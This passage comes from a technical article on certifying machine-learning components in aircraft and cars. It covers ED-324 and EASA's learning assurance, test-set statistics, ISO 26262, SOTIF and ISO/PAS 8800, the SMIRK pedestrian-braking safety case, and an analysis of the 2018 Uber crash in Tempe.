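The publication date has slipped several times. In February 2024, SAE Update (2024) reported that the committee was fine-tuning the draft for a ballot. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, a count that does not separate wording corrections from substantive objections. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comments from 1 August until mid-September. The committee was then planning a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. In June, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as in development. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for its half of the committee, *WG-114*, still showed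 a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The companion report of worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. Manufacturers may therefore have the standard for six months before they get official examples of how to apply it. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is also due in June 2027. The committee intends to cover more techniques of this kind in a second issue.

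### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

ED-324 shares its central ideas with EASA's guidance. EASA developed them in CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), a study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported that the study defined a framework for "learning assurance". One of its examples was a camera system that guides an aircraft to land. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process. EASA's main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples performs adequately on new data in operation.

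EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that justify confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the learned component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code, and the right side goes up through tests that check each stage. For machine learning, EASA and the committee use a W, which is two Vs side by side. In the first V, developers specify, train and verify the model. In the second, they put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

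Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera system that finds the runway and shows the pilot whether the aircraft is lined up. The developers first define its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work. These might be paved runways in daylight, 300 metres to 4 kilometres away, with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. The developers also write requirements for the machine-learning constituent, such as finding the runway in 99.9% of images.

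The developers then translate the ODD into data requirements. "Daylight" includes low sun, heavy cloud and glare from snow, so they must decide how many images they need of each condition, and from how many airports. They also decide how accurately people must mark the edges of the runway in the images.

After collecting the images, the developers check them against these requirements. EASA expects defined standards for completeness, accuracy and correct labelling. The developers then divide the images into one set for training, another for choosing between candidate models, and a third for the final test. These sets must be independent. If frames from the same landing appear in both the training set and the test set, the measured error rate may be too low because the network was trained on images of that landing.

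During training, the developers record which data, settings and software produced each version of the model. They don't have to prove that the training software works correctly unless they use the training process as evidence. EASA prefers them to rely on checks of the finished model.

The developers complete the first V by verifying the trained model. They measure its performance on the test set, estimate how well it will generalise, and check its robustness to noise, small changes to the image and abnormal conditions.

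The second V begins with implementation. Developers usually train networks on powerful computers with software unsuitable for aircraft, so they have to convert the model, which often means storing its weights less precisely. If eight bits represent each weight between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.004. The compiler that translates the network into instructions for the chip can also introduce errors. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a neural-network processor and its compiler, lists verifiable preservation of the model's meaning as one of the requirements for certification. DO-178C and DO-254 apply to this stage as usual.

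Finally, the developers test the model running on the target hardware, because checking the software and hardware separately cannot show that the model still performs as it did after training. Dmitriev and colleagues ran their Level D tests on a PC, so their network would still need this step. If the manufacturer later changes the processor or the development software, it must analyse the impact and repeat any work the change affects.

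The W-shaped process still leaves the individual weights unexplained. EASA therefore asks developers to explain the model's outputs as fully as its use requires, with different explanations for engineers and pilots. If developers cannot fully explain how the model works, EASA expects them to add other safety measures.

### How much a test set can guarantee

One of EASA's objectives asks developers for a quantified bound on generalisation, which is a limit on how far the error rate in service could differ from the measured one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, provides a simple bound of this kind. Suppose that a network's true error rate is *p*, and that it makes errors on a fraction *p̂* of *n* independent test images. Then, for any margin ε:

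P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

The developers choose ε and an acceptable probability, δ, that the measured rate is off by more than ε. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(2,000,000) is about 14.51. Dividing this by 0.000002 gives about 7.25 million images. If the network made errors on 0.5% of them, the developers could be highly confident that the true error rate was between 0.4% and 0.6%.

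A smaller margin (ε) requires far more additional images than greater confidence (a smaller δ). Relaxing δ to 10⁻³ would still require 3.8 million images, whereas tightening ε to 0.0001 would require 725 million.

If the network makes no errors in the test, far fewer images are needed. By the reasoning behind the 3/*p* rule, about 13,800 independent images without an error would show, at the same δ, that the error rate is below 0.001. Hoeffding's bound requires more images because it holds for every possible error rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

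Developers can apply the formula to a model only if they fixed its weights before looking at the test results. They can't count the training images. Training selects weights that do well on those images, so a low error rate on them is partly luck.

One way to correct for this is to multiply the right-hand side of the inequality by the number of networks that training could have produced. A network with a million eight-bit weights has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so the corrected formula requires about 2.8 trillion images. Researchers have tighter bounds, but using a separate test set is much simpler. The test set becomes less useful each time developers use its results to decide how to retrain, as Dmitriev and colleagues did.

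The images must also be independent, and frames from the same approach are not. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 7.25 million frames in about 67 hours. But if each approach counts as one independent sample, the developers need 7.25 million approaches.

Even a very large test set gives a misleading error rate if it represents the ODD badly. Suppose that the network makes errors on 10% of images with low sun over a wet runway, and on 0.1% of all others. If the difficult images make up 5% of those in service but only 0.1% of the test set, the measured error rate will be about 0.11% and the real one about 0.6%. The difference is nearly five times the supposed margin of 0.001. Hoeffding's bound does not apply to the error rate in service, because it covers only the mix of conditions that the developers sampled. Adding more images in the same proportions would only make the estimate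 of 0.11% more precise.

An average error rate can also hide a rare but dangerous condition. If the network always fails in a situation that occurs on one approach in 1,000, those failures add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate.

EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to find practical ways of meeting its learning-assurance objectives. According to EASA, the partners were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They worked on methods for assessing whether data is complete and representative, how well models generalise and how robust they are.

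Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A complete data set includes every relevant condition, while a representative one includes conditions in the proportions in which they occur in service. A representative data set may therefore contain very few examples of rare but dangerous conditions. If a developer describes the ODD with five parameters and divides each into four ranges, there are 1,024 combinations. Applying Hoeffding's bound to each combination separately, with the same overall δ, would take about 11 billion images.

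A more realistic approach is to test important conditions separately and weight the results by how often each condition is expected to occur in service. The developers have to estimate those weights, and a condition that nobody thought of gets no weight.

Robustness tests fill only part of this gap, because low sun on a wet runway changes much of the image by more than formal robustness proofs usually cover.

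### EASA's AI Levels

EASA classifies systems by how people and the AI share the work. The descriptions below follow a paper that EASA (2026) wrote for a conference of civil aviation authorities, and the examples are hypothetical camera systems.

| AI Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user interaction or link to decisions | Sorts stored runway images |
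| 1 | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide | Highlights the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands an aircraft with no pilot |

Levels 1 to 3 each have two sublevels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that people can override the AI's decisions at Level 3A but not at Level 3B.

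These levels are separate from the Design Assurance Level, which depends on the consequences of a failure. A Level 1 display only assists the pilot, but showing the runway in the wrong place just before touchdown could have severe consequences. EASA therefore uses both classifications to decide how much evidence a developer must provide. It also warns that a person "in the loop" is an adequate safeguard only if they have suitable training and alerts, and a realistic chance to take over.

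### From concept papers to regulation

EASA has developed its approach through a series of concept papers. The first, in December 2021, covered Level 1, and Issue 02, in March 2024, added Level 2. EASA says the objectives in Issue 02 can be used but are not definitive guidance. It already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover.

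On 10 November 2025, EASA began turning this work into regulation with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act and intends it as a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes it as covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2).

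EASA told Halldale that the proposal will initially limit how critical an AI system may be. Developers would have to define the operational domain and show that the training, validation and test data represent it. Systems could not keep learning in service, so any update would require offline training and a controlled change process. Organisations would also have to set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations once the system was in use. This monitoring might reveal operating conditions missing from the data, but only after the system had met them.

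The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It considers systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, this criterion would exclude most large neural networks. The association and EASA both oppose lower standards for AI than for other aircraft systems, but they disagree about whether test results and safeguards can make up for limited understanding. EASA would accept an incomplete explanation if other measures controlled the remaining risk.

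The public comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA had hoped to have ED-324 in time to support this rulemaking, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standard's timetable was EASA's main concern. EASA also wants the standard to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, and to reflect experience from several use cases and certification projects.

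EASA's exploratory work already covers more than the proposed rules or ED-324. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations where the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts.

Reinforcement learning makes verification harder because the training examples do not come with correct answers. Developers have to judge the model's behaviour over a sequence of decisions, rather than count how often its output differs from a label. They often do this in a simulator, which may be inaccurate.

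Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or Level 3B systems before 2050.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA started with individual applications. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, and used what it learned to write its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the roadmap as a set of principles rather than detailed certification rules. In it, the FAA tells developers to use existing safety processes wherever these work. The agency deals with new problems through issue papers, such as the one it agreed with Collins Aerospace.

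The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. The FAA will begin with learned models in low-criticality functions. It sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations as good places to gain experience. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the designers and developers must remain accountable.

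In its meetings with industry, the FAA listed six characteristics that developers should turn into requirements and support with evidence. The following table applies them to the runway camera.

| Characteristic | What the developers would examine |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the runway positions marked in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD, and what it does outside it, such as at night |
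| Expected error | The statistical error to expect on new images |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the image changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs |

This list explains the FAA's main reservation about ED-324, that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The criticism is partly justified, because Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence for the effect of good practice even on conventional software. But the calculations with Hoeffding's bound show that direct measurement depends on how well developers have sampled the conditions in service, and the main protection against poor sampling is a careful process for specifying and checking data. EASA also asks for measured performance, so the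 disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

DO-178C works internationally because both the FAA and EASA accept it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that without a shared standard for machine learning, manufacturers might have to certify the same component twice, and that the cost could deter them from using machine learning at all. They want both regulators to recognise ED-324 once it is published. The FAA's roadmap supports industry standards in principle, but the agency has not committed to ED-324.

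The FAA has also taken part in research. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* describes a joint project that included flight tests of a neural-network landing guidance system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, evaluates current verification methods and finds that it is still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence. Neither project sets requirements for manufacturers. As of 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies.

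## Cars: a pedestrian detector under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A car that brakes by itself for pedestrians has to recognise a person in a camera image, and carmakers use neural networks for this. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to such a detector. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers harm that a system can cause even when nothing in it is faulty. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI.

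### How ISO 26262 sets the integrity level

ISO 26262 first appeared in 2011, and the current edition dates from 2018. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the least strict, to D. To choose a level, engineers imagine a failure in a particular driving situation and grade three things:

| Factor | Question | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly could someone be hurt? | S1 (light or moderate injury) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
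| Exposure | How often is the car in a situation where this failure is dangerous? | E1 (very rarely) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time) |
| Controllability | Could the driver or others still prevent the harm? | C1 (at least 99% of drivers could) to C3 (fewer than 90% could) |

A table in the standard gives the ASIL for every combination, and it is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

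In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe an emergency-braking system whose two main hazards are failing to detect a pedestrian and braking when nobody is there, which they call ghost braking. They judge that either could kill. A driver who sees the pedestrian can still brake, but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. Suppose a team gave both hazards S3 and E3, but graded missed detection C1 and ghost braking C3. The totals would be 7 and 9, so detecting pedestrians would need only ASIL A, while preventing ghost braking would need ASIL C. If there were no driver to fall back on, missed detection would also be C3 and rise to ASIL C.

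Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard. The goal takes the hazard's ASIL, and so does every requirement they derive from the goal, including the software requirements.

### The software methods, and how many suit a neural network

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software. Like DO-178C, it is written for developers who work down from safety requirements through the architecture to individual units of code, then test back up. For each step it lists methods and marks them as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. For error handling, for example, it highly recommends graceful degradation (carrying on with reduced functions) at ASIL C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only at D. It also highly recommends MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, only at D.

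Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software methods in the standard's first edition. They assumed that programmers would still write the architecture and that a learned component would be one unit within it, so they assessed the 34 methods that apply to units. Roughly 14 of these (about 40%) did not apply to a learned component. The others applied directly or after adaptation.

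| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies directly | Testing at boundary values | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
| Applies directly | Fault injection | The tester can break links in the network or change weights at random |
| Needs adapting | Walk-through of the code | Reviewers cannot read a network's weights as they read code |
| Does not apply | Rule against using one variable name for several purposes | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to a variable name |

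The result was worse for the most critical software, because most of the highly recommended methods that applied directly were for the lower ASILs. Salay and colleagues found that Part 6 favours languages such as C and Java, and fits poorly even with hand-written programs in some other styles. They proposed that ISO define methods by their purpose. For example, the rule on variable names exists to make code clear, so a developer could instead use any accepted way of making a design clearer. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapts the requirements of Part 6 to supervised learning one by one, and proposes new requirements where there are gaps.

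Even with rewritten methods, nobody can completely specify what counts as a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues suggest partial rules, such as rejecting any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall. The rest of the specification has to come from labelled examples, and people do not label consistently. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of each person's second labels matched their first.

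### Missing a pedestrian when nothing is broken

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as arising from malfunctioning behaviour, but a pedestrian detector can miss someone even when nothing in it is faulty. For example, it might miss a pedestrian in a dark coat who steps out in front of a dark hedge, although the camera and processor work, the code runs the network exactly as trained, and the network stays within its permitted error rate.

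ISO 21448 covers such cases. ISO published it as a full standard in 2022 under the title "Safety of the intended functionality", usually shortened to SOTIF. In SOTIF's terms, the detector's weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it, here the dark coat and hedge, are a triggering condition. SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but not deliberate attacks.

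The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Tests have shown that the detector misses people in low sun |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car would hit someone |

Engineers aim to make both hazardous groups acceptably small. For each known hazardous scenario, they look for the triggering conditions, improve the system or restrict where it may operate, and test it again. They search for unknown scenarios, for example by driving on many kinds of road or generating random situations in a simulator, and handle the hazardous ones they find in the same way. They stop when they estimate that the remaining risk is low enough.

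The 3/*p* rule limits that estimate. If a test fleet drives for 30,000 hours without meeting a new hazardous scenario, its engineers can be 95% confident that such scenarios occur less than once in 10,000 hours, provided that customers drive in similar conditions. SOTIF gives engineers a process for dealing with a detector's weaknesses, but it does not make rare weaknesses easier to find.

### SMIRK, an emergency-braking system with a public safety case

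Borg and colleagues built their system, SMIRK, to give other researchers a complete example to examine, and they published its software, data and safety case. They work at the Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and several engineering companies. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, Pro-SiVIC, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

The operational design domain was made as easy as possible. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

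SMIRK decides whether to brake in several steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is under four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. It is a later version of the type of detector that Dmitriev and colleagues used for runway signs.
3. If the network finds one, an anomaly filter checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
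4. Hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

The anomaly filter, which is meant to prevent ghost braking, is a second neural network trained to compress a picture and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data.

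### Building the safety case with AMLAS

Borg and colleagues used SOTIF for the system as a whole and a method called AMLAS for the pedestrian detector and its filter. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS at the University of York and published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages, which involve 34 items such as requirements, data sets and test results. Each stage has a template for its part of the safety argument, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

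In stage 1, developers set the scope by working out what the learned component must contribute to meeting the whole system's safety requirements. SMIRK has one such requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so the component must detect pedestrians and reject other objects. AMLAS assumes the system requirements are already set, so Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to combine it with guidance on the whole system, such as UL 4600 for driverless vehicles or SCSC-153 for autonomous systems generally.

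In stage 2, developers turn these needs into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. For example, SMIRK must detect 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, whatever their size, upright pose or appearance. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements. The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked in simulation that it was good enough for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. Shahbeigi and Hawkins see a general weakness in AMLAS, which specifies what developers must demonstrate but gives no detailed method for writing the requirements.

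Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The SMIRK team wrote data requirements for each property and recorded which detector requirements they support. This restores traceability as far as the data. The team then generated the images with scripts. Each of eight human figures appears in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and each of five geometric shapes appears in 20.

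The team divided the data by pedestrian figure to keep the tests independent. The training images show only three adults, two men and a woman. Two other adults appear in the developers' own tests, and a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker appear only in the final verification.

In stage 4, developers train the model, record their decisions and test it themselves. On the SMIRK team's 139,526 test images, the detector found nearly all the pedestrians but mistook many cones and spheres for people. Within 80 metres, it made false detections in 0.42% of images, more than four times the limit. Adding the anomaly filter reduced the rate to 0.012%.

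Stage 5 is verification by people who did not develop the model, using data that played no part in its development. Engineers from another company in the project tested SMIRK's detector on 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
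| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row makes the detector look worse than it is, because the engineers divided by all images, including those with no pedestrian. Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector and filter together meet every requirement. For the last row, they compare the result with a limit of 3%, but their written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image runs. By that limit, the detector passes alone but fails with the filter.

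The filter also makes missed pedestrians, the more important error, much more common. Within 80 metres it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. About 92% of the extra misses are images of the construction worker, a pattern that the overall detection rate of 94.4% does not show. Nobody in the training data wears work clothes. The filter can recognise that something looks unfamiliar, but it cannot distinguish a traffic cone from a person in unfamiliar clothes, and SMIRK does not brake for either.

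In stage 6, developers install the model in the complete system and test the whole system. For SMIRK, the test conditions could be combined in 2,430 ways. The team chose 25 scenarios that together include every pair of conditions at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed it. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before hitting them. In another 13 scenarios, SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes.

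The team repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings and again judged them successful. Across both rounds, SMIRK braked in all 50 scenarios with a pedestrian. Even if these scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, the 3/*p* rule would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of such encounters.

### Why five frames may give only one chance

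The justification for letting the detector miss as many as 7% of pedestrians is that the camera takes many images of the same person. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They require a stop-sign detector to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, because the car has several chances to detect each sign.

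Suppose that a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing the person in five frames running is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000

But if the detector misses a person because of their dark coat, it will probably miss them in the next frame too. When one cause makes the detector fail in all five frames, the probability of missing the person throughout stays near 10%, which is 10,000 times higher than if the misses were independent. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so a test that only counts frames cannot reveal the difference.

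Even a small proportion of shared causes is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose that in 1% of encounters something blinds the detector completely, and that in the other 99% it misses about 9.1% of frames independently. The overall miss rate is still 10% per frame. The probability of five misses in a row is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091⁵ ≈ 0.01

The independent misses add less than 0.00001 to this figure. Reducing them would lower the error rate per frame but hardly change the number of people the car fails to detect.

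SMIRK's results show that misses cluster. Without the filter, the detector missed about 0.14% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 3 of the 152,395 runs of five images would have contained two or more, but Borg and colleagues counted 201. One likely cause is that the detector has trouble detecting people who are only partly in the image, and a person walking into view stays partly visible for several images in a row.

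The filter makes the later frames even less useful. SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if the filter rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores it from then on. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but if the filter wrongly rejects a pedestrian even once, SMIRK can no longer brake for that pedestrian.

Developers can deal with this by measuring how often the system misses a person throughout an encounter. They can also add a sensor with different weaknesses. SMIRK has a radar, but uses it only to detect objects, and relies on a network to identify people in the camera images. If the network fails to recognise someone, the car does not brake, even if the radar has detected them.

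### What a case built on simulation cannot show

SMIRK's safety case shows that a team can complete all the AMLAS stages and gives evidence about how the detector behaves in one simulator, but it cannot show how often the detector would miss people or trigger unnecessary braking on a real road.

False detections are especially hard to study in a simulator. On a real road, the camera records bins, statues, posters of people and many other things that nobody chose to include. SMIRK's simulator shows only what a script adds, and little except the clouds changes between runs. About 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian, and the only object in any of these is a cylinder. SMIRK's low rate of ghost braking therefore applies only to empty roads and simple shapes. Borg and colleagues regard it as an open question how to specify this part of a synthetic data set.

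The radar is also simplified. Every pedestrian in the simulator produces the same radar signal, and every geometric shape produces the signal of a sphere. The researchers acknowledge that more realistic signals might have changed the system test results.

Simulation is weakest at finding SOTIF's unknown hazardous scenarios. It can reveal an unexpected combination of things its developers have modelled, such as a running child at an awkward angle, but only data from real roads can reveal the effect of something they left out, such as dirt on the lens or a person pushing a bicycle. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, and the work on data and deployment to change the most.

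### ISO/PAS 8800 and the next edition of ISO 26262

When Borg and colleagues wrote their safety case, ISO had not published a document on AI in cars. It has since published one, ISO/PAS 8800. This is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard because it needs less international agreement.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the two older standards by adding detail on AI to both. ISO 26262 still applies when a chip fails or a programmer makes a mistake in the code that runs a network. ISO 21448 applies when the network runs correctly but its output is not good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for developers to bring the evidence together in an assurance argument.

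Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and state them as properties they can measure over a defined range of inputs. For SMIRK, this would mean justifying the 93% detection rate by the risk to pedestrians. Developers should also follow a separate life cycle for data sets, in which they specify, design, collect, check and maintain the data, and analyse how data errors could cause harm. A team working this way should notice before training that its images include nobody in work clothes. The specification also covers monitoring after the car goes on sale, which can reveal conditions that the developers missed.

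Padma Iyenghar, a functional-safety consultant, argues that ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the full life cycle of a model. She made the argument in *Safety Systems* (2025), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. In her view, developers and independent certifiers still lack a clear and uniform procedure. However, she cites the 2023 draft, so some of her criticism may not apply to the published text.

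Iyenghar and two co-authors propose adding three phases to ISO 26262, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Each phase would have required properties, such as complete data or a robust model, and a list of suitable tests. They took the tests from ISO/PAS 8800 and an ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems, and graded their rigour with a scheme inspired by IEC 61508. The proposal would give assessors something definite to check, but it relies on expert judgement to choose the properties and tests. It also covers only ASIL A and B, so it leaves out the most critical uses, as does the first issue of aviation's ED-324.

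ISO is working on a third edition of ISO 26262, but the 2018 edition still applies, and its software methods are designed for hand-written code. A carmaker that uses a neural network must therefore decide which of those methods to replace with evidence gathered under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and persuade its assessors that this evidence is good enough.

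## Cars: the 2018 Tempe crash and safety cases for driverless vehicles

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software had trouble recognising the woman, but Uber's decisions about design and testing made that weakness much more dangerous.

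### The last six seconds

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system combined their data to detect objects and classify each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as stationary.

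When the classification changed, the system discarded the tracking history and started again. It also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although it could predict that a person would cross from their movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
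| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
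| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification changed, it had only one position to work from, which was not enough to calculate her direction or speed. When the classification stayed the same for long enough to predict movement, the system treated her as a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the lane she was crossing. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

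### The delay before braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but got no alert when the delay began.

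After that second, the system was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe.

The speeds in the NTSB's timeline put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. It was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s. At a constant deceleration *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop:

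19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

The system therefore could not have stopped in time within its own limits, but it could have hit her more slowly. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² instantly, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph instead of 39 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped little, because under the 5 m/s³ limit the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up fully, and the impact speed would still have been between 30 and 35 mph.

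After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the system to brake even when it could not avoid a collision. With these settings, the same rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 24 mph.

Uber also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar scenarios, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

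### The disabled factory braking

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

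Uber and Volvo solved the technical problems after the crash. Uber changed the frequency of its radars, and the two companies set rules for which system's braking commands took priority.

### The operator and the company

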